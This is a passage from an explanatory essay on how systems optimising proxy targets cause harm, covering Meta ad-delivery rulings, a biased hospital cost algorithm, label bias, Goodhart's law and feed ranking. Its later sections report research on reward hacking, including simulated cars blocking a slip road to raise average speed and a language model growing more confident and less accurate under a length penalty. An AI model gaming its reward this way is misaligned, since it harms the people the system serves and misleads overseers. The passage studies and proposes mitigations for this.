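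Splitting a budget equally between groups does not guarantee equal audiences. If it costs $10 to reach 1,000 men and $12.50 to reach 1,000 women, then $10 for each group reaches 1,000 men and 800 women. Each characteristic an advertiser wants to balance also multiplies the number of campaigns. Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, and Meta does not let housing advertisers target by race or sex. Imana and colleagues therefore suggest that Meta split budgets for advertisers, using the estimates of race it already makes. Meta could also keep its current system but bear part of the cost, or require that the correction not reduce an ad's total impressions.

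### Job advertisements in Europe and the end of court oversight

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch users. The campaign group Global Witness and the Dutch foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann had brought the case, according to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira. The algorithm had mainly shown ads for "typically female professions" to women. Dotto reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the institute held Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

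On October 10, 2025, France's Defender of Rights similarly found that Meta's system treats users differently because of their gender, and that this amounts to indirect sex discrimination. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the watchdog recommended measures to make job ads non-discriminatory. In November, Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta had rejected the ruling.

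The U.S. Department of Justice announced in January 2023 that a court would oversee the housing system until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and neither the department nor Meta appears to have announced an extension or said whether the system is still running. The government's case summary, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by Guidehouse, the latest covering ads up to August 2024. Meta must still obey the Fair Housing Act, but it no longer has to meet the coverage targets unless the parties extended the settlement.

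## What happens when a system accurately predicts the wrong thing?

Meta's correction applies to impressions, which are a proxy for access to housing. When a target is a poor proxy, a system can predict it accurately, pass common fairness tests and still harm people. An unusually well-documented case comes from an American hospital, where researchers obtained both a commercial tool's scores and the medical records of the patients it scored.

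### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, health organisations apply this kind of software to roughly 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital, comparing 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients, all insured.

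The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to give each patient a risk score for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th, it asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolment.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

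The explanation lies in what the tool predicted, which was each patient's total medical cost. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less was spent on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poor patients' difficulty reaching a doctor, Black patients' lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

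Even a model that predicted cost perfectly would have ranked Black patients below white patients who were less sick. A model that perfectly predicted need for care would have ranked them correctly, so the problem was the choice of cost as the target.

The usual fairness measures would not have helped much. The scores were already calibrated for cost. Demographic parity, which equalises selection rates, would have made matters worse by selecting fewer Black patients, who were about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile. Black patients received less care for each illness, but they were so much sicker on average (1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2) that they still cost 12% more than white patients overall. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

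### How many more Black patients would qualify?

In the first of two analyses, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a hospital with no racial gap in health at the cut-off. They swapped a white patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it whenever the white patient had fewer chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure measures the size of the disparity and comes from the simulation, not from a working tool.

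The researchers also trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. "Avoidable costs" here means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
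| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target therefore raises the figure from 14.1% to 26.7%. The 14.1% differs from the commercial tool's 17.7% because the researchers built their own cost model from the hospital's data, while the commercial tool came from a national dataset. The 26.7% is well below 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year, and a real tool has to predict those in advance.

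The models differed much more in whom they selected than in how well they predicted each outcome. A developer who looked only at overall performance would have had little reason to prefer one model over another.

Doctors didn't make up for the tool's error either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rate as the doctors did, would have made the figure 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have raised it to 26.9%.

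Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It measured 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, so the new scores tracked illness much more equally. These figures don't show how many more Black patients later received care, or whether their health improved.

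### Biased labels

Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded outcome, or label, and the outcome of interest. Occasional typing errors in patients' costs tend to cancel out over many patients, but if one group receives less care for the same illness, more data will only make the model reproduce that difference more precisely. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes the same problem in crime records, because police concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, and in medical records, because people with worse access to care are more often undiagnosed.

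Inputs can have a similar fault. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) gives the example of an employer that uses days worked in the past three years to estimate job stability, which counts against women who took maternity leave. An employer with a sound measure of the outcome could discover that these women do just as well in the job. If the label is biased, though, the data used to check the model have the same fault as the training data.

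Engineers can sometimes correct biased labels mathematically. Suppose the imaginary welfare office records errors in 9% of northern files and 5% of southern ones. If it knew that investigators find 90% of northern errors and 50% of southern ones, it could work out that the true rate is 10% in both districts. But it would record the same 9% and 5% if investigators found every error and the north really had more of them. The office needs to know the detection rates, which the files don't contain. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that the published corrections rely on simplifying assumptions. *ProbLog4Fairness* mentions one of these, that the labels are always correct for the group that doesn't face discrimination.

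### When more information makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that when a label is a biased proxy for the true outcome, adding a feature can improve a model's predictions of the label but worsen its predictions of the outcome. This can happen when engineers follow the usual practice of giving a model all the data they have, on the theory that training will use whatever helps and ignore the rest.

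Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that engineers might add. Let Ŷ(X, Z) be the best prediction of the proxy from all the features. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that adding Z changes the average squared error on the true outcome by

E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2 × E[Cov(Ŷ(X, Z), Y | X)]

The difference between the two variances is the improvement in predicting the proxy, which is never negative. Here it adds to the error, because using Z raises some people's scores and lowers others', and those changes are mistakes unless the true outcome moves with them. The covariance measures whether it does. If the covariance is zero or negative, any feature that changes the predictions makes them worse at predicting the true outcome.

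Suppose a single feature, Z, has a linear effect. Engineers should leave it out if, among people who are alike on the other features, its correlation with the true outcome is zero or has the opposite sign from its correlation with the proxy.

The rule doesn't catch every harmful feature. In the linear case, the formula implies that Z helps only if its effect on the true outcome has the same sign as its effect on the proxy and is more than half as large. Suppose a northern applicant is 10 percentage points more likely to have a recorded error than a southern applicant with the same answers, but only 2 points more likely to have made one. A model that includes the district overstates the true difference by 8 points, while one that omits it understates it by 2. The two models would do equally well if the true difference were 5 points.

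A feature can have opposite relationships with a proxy and the true outcome when the feature and the true outcome both help cause the proxy. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' main example of such a proxy is arrests, which depend on what people do and on how heavily police patrol the areas where those people live.

In each of two hypothetical neighbourhoods, half the residents have an 80% chance of committing an offence in any year, and the other half have a 20% chance. Police catch half of the offences in the first neighbourhood and a tenth of those in the second. One person from each neighbourhood has been arrested exactly once in the past two years.

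| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an offence next year | 64% | 67% |
| Chance of an arrest next year | 32% | 7% |

The person in the heavily policed area is slightly less likely to offend, because police there catch half of all offences, so one year out of two without an arrest is better evidence of good behaviour. But this person is nearly five times as likely to be arrested. A model that uses the neighbourhood will predict arrests much better, and a judge who reads its score as a risk of crime will detain the wrong person. A model that uses only the number of past arrests will give both people the same score, which is much closer to the truth about their risk of offending.

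The result depends on people in the two areas behaving alike. If offending is much more common in the heavily policed area, knowing the neighbourhood does help predict crime, and leaving it out makes the predictions worse.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this with records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. They trained one model to predict rearrest from age and number of past arrests, and another that also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Nobody knew which of these people had really committed further crimes, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a probability of reoffending of

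logit⁻¹(−1 − age/100 + past arrests/2 + ρZ)

where logit⁻¹ converts any number into a probability, Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ sets how the district relates to crime among people of the same age and record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability is 43% outside the heavily policed districts. Inside them it is 31% if ρ is −0.5, and 55% if ρ is 0.5.

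The simpler model was better at distinguishing future offenders from others when ρ was negative, and the fuller model was better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The experiment cannot determine which value of ρ is right for that county, so the choice of features depends on a belief about crime that arrest records alone cannot confirm.

The healthcare data allowed a more direct test because they include both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a version released by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which artificial records imitate the real ones to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including demographic details and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases in the following year at every programme size they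 tried, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

Feature selection is part of implementation, so better engineering reduced a harm that came from the target. But the researchers could confirm the improvement only because they had a measure of illness, and a hospital with that measure could train a model to predict illness directly. Dropping features is most useful when nobody has enough data on the true outcome to train a model, but someone knows the subject well enough to judge which features are misleading.

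Sometimes the right response to a racial disparity is adding information rather than removing it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score in which the error came from an input, family history of disease, that was more often underreported for Black participants. Adding race to the model stopped it from underestimating Black participants' risk and raised their share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

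### Finding a biased target

Recent methods are designed to detect a biased target before anyone builds the full system. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes one called AEquity. Its basic idea is that if a label such as "high risk" means the same thing for Black and white patients, the patients who receive it should be about equally complex for a learning program to model in both groups.

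To measure this, AEquity uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then tries to reconstruct it. AEquity trains the network on increasing numbers of records from one group with one label and tracks how quickly the reconstruction error falls. It then estimates from that curve how many records the network needs and reports the base-2 logarithm of that number.

Gulamali and colleagues tested AEquity on the hospital data with 1,024 patients, about 3% of the total. When they defined high risk by total cost, the two groups' AEquity values differed by 0.47, which means one group needed about 1.4 times as many records as the other. When they defined it by active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant. With a small sample, AEquity therefore led them to the same target that Obermeyer and colleagues had chosen. Among low-risk patients, some difference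 between the groups remained with either target.

This was a test with a known answer, and AEquity can only compare targets that someone has already thought of and recorded. It also searches for the target on which the groups differ least, which may not be the one that matters. In a national health survey, Gulamali and colleagues found a smaller racial difference for death within five years (0.60) than for death within one year (1.00), and chose the five-year target. A clinic that wants to know who is in immediate danger would then get a prediction of death within five years instead. Gulamali and colleagues did not use AEquity to look for label bias in chest X-rays, because they had no more reliable labels for comparison.

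*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) tests a way to find individual wrong labels. An influence function estimates how much each training example affects a model's predictions. The researchers reversed 20% of the labels for one class of chest X-ray and found that the wrongly labelled images consistently had higher influence scores. The method could help a hospital whose staff misread some scans. It is less likely to expose the problem with the cost tool, because each patient's bill could be correct.

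These methods also need an organisation willing to use them. Obermeyer discussed how far the industry has come since the 2019 study on KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026). Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, writes that hospitals are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government narrows its requirements. Runquist wants hospital leaders to audit tools for equity before buying them and to require transparency in vendor contracts. Buyers can discover a target like total cost by asking what a tool predicts, which takes no special software.

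### When a better target exists

Obermeyer and colleagues could replace cost with a measure of illness because hospitals already record diagnoses and test results. Illness is a closer proxy than cost for what the programme is meant to identify, but it is still a proxy. Doctors can't record a condition in someone who never sees them, so a count of diagnosed illnesses may still understate Black patients' needs. The programme is also supposed to help the patients who would benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. A very sick patient whom extra appointments cannot help would still score highly on the new target.

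Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a smaller group when it is too expensive to measure for everyone. The welfare office could have its best investigators recheck 200 random files from each district without knowing what their colleagues had found. That might be too few files to train a model, but enough to show whether the original investigators had been searching harder in the north.

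Crime is much harder to measure, because offences that nobody reports leave no official record. Using convictions instead of arrests would not solve this, since the police normally have to catch someone before a court can convict them. Researchers have found independent measures for a few offences. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite one study that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements, and another that used surveys and direct observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle. Most offences that concern a judge have no such measure. Developers can test their model under a range of assumptions, as in the felony study, but they can't train it on crimes that nobody knows about.

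When a better target exists, switching to it can remove a harm that would remain however well the system predicted the old one. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that developers can fix label biases without a new training technique. But a new target changes the task objective, which the people who commissioned the system may not want. Patients chosen for their predicted illnesses accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen for their predicted costs. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients loses nothing it cares about by switching, but an insurer may object to the change. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that these programmes exist at least partly to save money.

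Total cost is a questionable target even for an insurer. The programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so avoidable costs are closer to what an insurer could hope to save. Changing the target from total to avoidable costs raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%, and an insurer could accept that change and still aim to save money. Predicting illness raised the share to 26.7%, but an insurer interested only in savings would have no reason to choose that target.

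## Can constraints repair an incomplete objective?

Hospitals could have used a better target than cost, but often even the best available target leaves something out because nobody can measure everything that matters. Engineers can still add constraints, optimise the target less aggressively, or revise it when problems appear. These measures can all prevent harm, but they require some knowledge of what the target omits.

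### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical patterns tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes several ways that optimising a proxy can fail. The mildest is imperfect correlation between the proxy and the goal. A basketball team that picks players by height alone will miss some better, shorter players, but its choices will probably still beat random ones. The failure is worse when optimisation reaches extremes where the correlation no longer holds, because this can happen suddenly and without warning.

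*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pursuing a measure depends on how often the measure is very wrong. If huge errors are fairly common, the highest scores may come mostly from errors, and pursuing those scores can damage the true goal rather than just fail to help it.

Rewarding a means to an end, even slightly, can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a robot earns 100 points for finishing a project and then needs 1,000 steps before it can finish another. Its designers add 5 points for every step it spends in the laboratory, because projects require a laboratory. It then earns about 0.1 points per step by finishing projects and 5 points per step by standing in the laboratory forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that such misalignment can occur in a simple setting of this kind.

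### What happens to the goods left out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a machine whose target includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better for the person, but the attributes draw on the same limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The machine keeps changing the world until its target is as high as possible.

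If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective is at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could take resources from that attribute and use them to raise its target. In one example, a social media feed that optimizes for advertising revenue and engagement quality raises overall value at first, then lowers it by reducing diversity and community well-being.

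This loss may be small or unlimited. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete target eventually pushes true value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, the possible states with at least a given value must always form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition typically holds when people care less about each extra unit of something they already have plenty of. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause the loss.

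*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) credits the economists Holmström and Milgrom with a similar result from 1991, that employees shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure. But *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) notes that effort on one task can also make another easier. If the imaginary welfare office trains its investigators to find overpayments by reading payslips more carefully, they may find more underpayments too.

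### The same constraint can help or harm

Suppose an advice service has 12 units of effort to divide among usefulness (u), honesty (h) and a third good (w), such as privacy. Its true value is

√u + √h + √w

Because of the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The target includes only usefulness, and the managers consider requiring at least 4 units of honesty.

| | u | h | w | True value |
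|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible division | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| Maximise u, no floor | 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |
| Maximise u, with h at least 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4.83 |
| Hold u at 8, no floor | 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| Hold u at 8, with h at least 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4.83 |

When the service maximises usefulness, the honesty floor takes 4 units from usefulness, which has too many, and true value rises. When a contract holds usefulness at 8, the 2 extra units of honesty can come only from the third good. The extra honesty adds 0.59 to the total, but the loss to the third good subtracts 1.41, so the total falls. A second floor of 4 units for the third good would give the best division, but the managers would have to know that this good needed protection.

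*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in a small language model. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward came from a second model that had learned which answers people prefer. Such models often give longer answers higher scores, so the researchers subtracted a penalty for length.

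| | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens, or pieces of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model became more confident while getting more trivia questions wrong. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a test that used only those would have missed the problem. Training without the length penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes. One likely reason is that a model trained to use fewer words leaves out expressions of doubt.

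Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. The score can fail because the corrected model may write answers unlike those in the collection. Testers can tell the difference if they examine the model's output after training and measure the other qualities that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reported enough to do this.

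### When is a proxy impossible to game?

It would be simpler to find a proxy that needs no constraints. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when this is possible. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. They call a proxy and the true reward "hackable" if there are two available policies, π and π′, for which

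J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the total reward a policy can expect. Switching from π to π′ then looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward at each step depends only on the current situation and action. Suppose the available policies include an open set, meaning a policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Then a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same value. The set of all policies contains an open set, as does the set of policies that score within any fixed margin of the best, so considering only good policies does not avoid this result.

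The theorem is so restrictive because expected reward is a sum. Each term is how often the policy takes an action in a given situation, multiplied by the reward for doing so. A reward therefore works like a direction on a map, and a policy's score is how far it lies in that direction. Suppose the proxy points north and the true reward points north-east. A small step to the west-north-west goes slightly north but away from the north-east, so it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Some such step exists whenever the two directions differ, and an open set of policies always contains a small enough version of it.

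With a finite list of policies, that step may not lead to another policy. Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy then always exists, as long as at least two of the policies behave differently. They imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable. If it can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy scores a worse policy higher than a better one. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, earns 0.5 points on both measures, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true objective.

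The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies that reveal the conflict, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular system will go wrong. It does rule out a general guarantee for an imperfect proxy, which leaves engineers to restrict either the policies or the amount of optimisation.

### Stopping early

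Optimising a reasonable proxy usually helps at first. Geometrically, the policy first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches the boundary of what is possible and has to move along it, which may lead away from the true goal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments on small simulated environments.

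One proposed rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin(θ) times its maximum possible rate, where θ is the largest angle that the engineers think could separate the proxy from the true reward. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. The rule prevented every decline in the true reward in experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops training as soon as any candidate for the true reward within the assumed angle might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the engineers underestimate the angle, the rule may give no protection.

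### Staying close to a trusted policy

Engineers can also keep a system near behaviour that people already accept. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero in the situations that a trusted policy encounters. They say nothing about other situations, where the two may differ by any amount. If the new policy never does anything that the trusted one never does, then

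true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the trusted policy, in standard deviations. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour departs from the trusted policy's. If the new policy does only half of what the trusted one does, but twice as often, χ² is 1. If it does only a tenth, but ten times as often, χ² is 9.

Suppose r is 0.8. A proxy gain of 0.9 with a χ² of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If training continues until the proxy gain is 1.5 and χ² is 9, the lower bound falls to −0.375, so the new policy may be worse than the old one. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train with a proxy reward reduced by a penalty for distance from the old policy.

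They tested this in three simulations where they knew the true reward. In the first, self-driving cars learned to maximise average speed, although the real aim was short journeys. Without a penalty, the cars blocked a slip road so that traffic already on the motorway could move faster. In the second, the system chose pandemic restrictions using a target that left out the political damage they could do. In the third, it set insulin doses using a target that favoured cheap treatment over health. The table shows the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

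| | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with distance penalty | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented disaster in all three cases. It also achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the trusted policy for traffic and insulin, but only 11% for the pandemic. These figures somewhat overstate what an operator could expect, because the researchers report results for the penalty strength that worked best on the true reward, which an operator wouldn't know.

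A penalty's effect also depends on which differences from the trusted policy it covers. In the insulin simulation, small changes to each dose could add up to dangerous glucose levels. A penalty on dose changes alone gave a result of −74.8, slightly worse than the trusted policy. A penalty that also covered the resulting glucose levels did better. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly criticize adding explicit constraints to a reward, saying that this shifts the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints.

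Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In their tests, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But someone still has to choose the correlation, and there is no principled way to do so. Liu and colleagues tried several values and settled on figures from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. A second version, which uses a list of the features that might matter, lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list.

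None of these methods makes the target more complete. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that reducing optimisation pressure does not fix an unreliable reward. A trusted policy can also have faults. If Amsterdam had kept Smart Check close to its caseworkers' past decisions, the system would probably have preserved their bias against women and Dutch applicants.

### Using several targets

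The advice service could add honesty to its target. If it maximises √u + √h, it gives 6 units to each and none to the third good, for a true value of 4.90. If it includes all three but counts usefulness double, it maximises 2√u + √h + √w and gives them 8, 2 and 2 units, for a true value of 5.66. In this example, including all three goods with the wrong weights gives a better result than leaving one out.

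The form of the target also matters. If the service maximises u + h/2 + w/2, it puts every unit into usefulness and the value falls back to 3.46, even though the target includes all three goods. A plain weighted sum does not reflect that the tenth unit of usefulness is worth less than the first unit of honesty.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) identifies another problem with weighted sums in systems that respond to prompts. Engineers often train such a system towards one maximum score for all prompts, but its responses to some prompts can't reach that score. Continuing to train towards it on those prompts encourages the system to find shortcuts.

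### Revising the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies for an incomplete target. The first is to keep everything outside the target constant. If the advice service starts with 2 units of usefulness, 4 units of every other good and 2 unused units, it can raise usefulness to 4 without reducing any other good. With no unused units, it can't raise usefulness. This remedy also requires specifying what the machine must leave alone, which is difficult when the list is long or nobody has written it down.

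The second remedy is to change the target regularly, each time choosing the goods for which an extra unit of resources would add most value. Suppose the service has 8 units of usefulness, 3 of honesty and 1 of the third good. Targeting the third good is safe at first, because another unit of it adds 0.41 in value, while taking that unit from usefulness loses 0.18 and taking it from honesty loses 0.32. If nobody changes the target again, all 12 units end up in the third good and the value is 3.46. People must therefore react faster than the machine changes the world. The machine must also not waste resources, or it could destroy a lot of honesty for a tiny gain in its target.

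Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible division. At each stage, the machine trades between the good where an extra unit is worth most and the good where it is worth least, and leaves the rest unchanged. But the people in this model can see every good and know what it is worth. They just can't put all the goods into the target at once.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) offers a more practical way to revise a target. Its method trains a policy on the proxy reward and collects judgements of whether that policy behaves better or worse than a reference policy. It then learns a correction, mainly by lowering the reward for steps where the proxy reward was too high, and trains again. The reference policy need not be good, since the method still worked with a random one.

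The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulations and on a simple game about watering tomatoes. It outperformed the reference policy in all four and matched or beat every competing method, usually with fewer judgements. When they continued training on the repaired reward, results for traffic and the pandemic held up or improved, but the insulin policy eventually deteriorated. The judgements came from a computer with access to the true reward. In a real hospital, doctors would have to compare the treatment records, and they could not correct the target for harms missing from those records.

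## Can a feed built for engagement be made less divisive?

Social media companies record what users do, but they seldom ask whether people were glad to have seen a post. Their feeds therefore use engagement, meaning behaviour such as likes, replies and viewing time, as a proxy for what people want to see. Critics say this favours angry and partisan posts. Researchers have tested several other rankings on real users, and some made feeds less hostile, but the effects on political attitudes were small or absent.

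### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens the app, models estimate how likely that person is to respond to each available post in various ways. The feed adds up the estimates, with a weight for each kind of response, and shows the highest totals first:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) used ten predictions about user behavior, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. The company chooses how much weight each prediction gets. According to Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, X gives replies much more weight than likes, although replies make up less than 7% of interactions.

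Suppose a feed counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 20. A clear explanation of a local tax has a 10% chance of a like from a reader and a 0.5% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. An insult to the reader's party has a 2% chance of each, so it scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. The feed ranks the insult first, although the reader is five times as likely to like the explanation. The order would reverse if a reply counted for less than about five likes.

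Better predictions would not make the feed less divisive. A perfect model would identify which readers will reply angrily to an insult, and the feed would show it to them first. The weights on different types of engagement are part of the task objective, so a company that changes them is changing the objective.

### An audit of Twitter

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so they could not pick the most striking results afterwards. For each of 806 American users, they collected the first ten tweets that each feed would have shown. The users then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together.

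The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
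| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the engagement feed as a whole, so engagement is of some use as a proxy for what they want. For political tweets, though, the ranking favoured ones that people wanted less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the engagement feed, so a company that looked only at time spent would have considered the feed a success.

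The comparison may understate the ranking's influence, because the ranking may have affected the chronological feed too. People may have learned to write the kind of tweet it promotes, and users may have followed accounts it showed them. However, the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about twenty tweets is unlike ordinary scrolling.

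### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets. A tweet earned 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user didn't want to see more like it. The feed kept the ten tweets with the most points and broke ties at random. It contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, and users felt happier.

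But hostility fell almost entirely because the new feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Partisan tweets became rarer mainly because fewer came from the other side. Such a feed might therefore reinforce what people already believe. The new feed also didn't improve readers' feelings about the other side significantly more than the engagement feed did.

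What users say they want may be a better proxy for what they value than what they engage with, but a feed ranked this way still ignores what everyone else wants. For example, a Republican insulted by a tweet has no say in whether it appears in a Democrat's feed.

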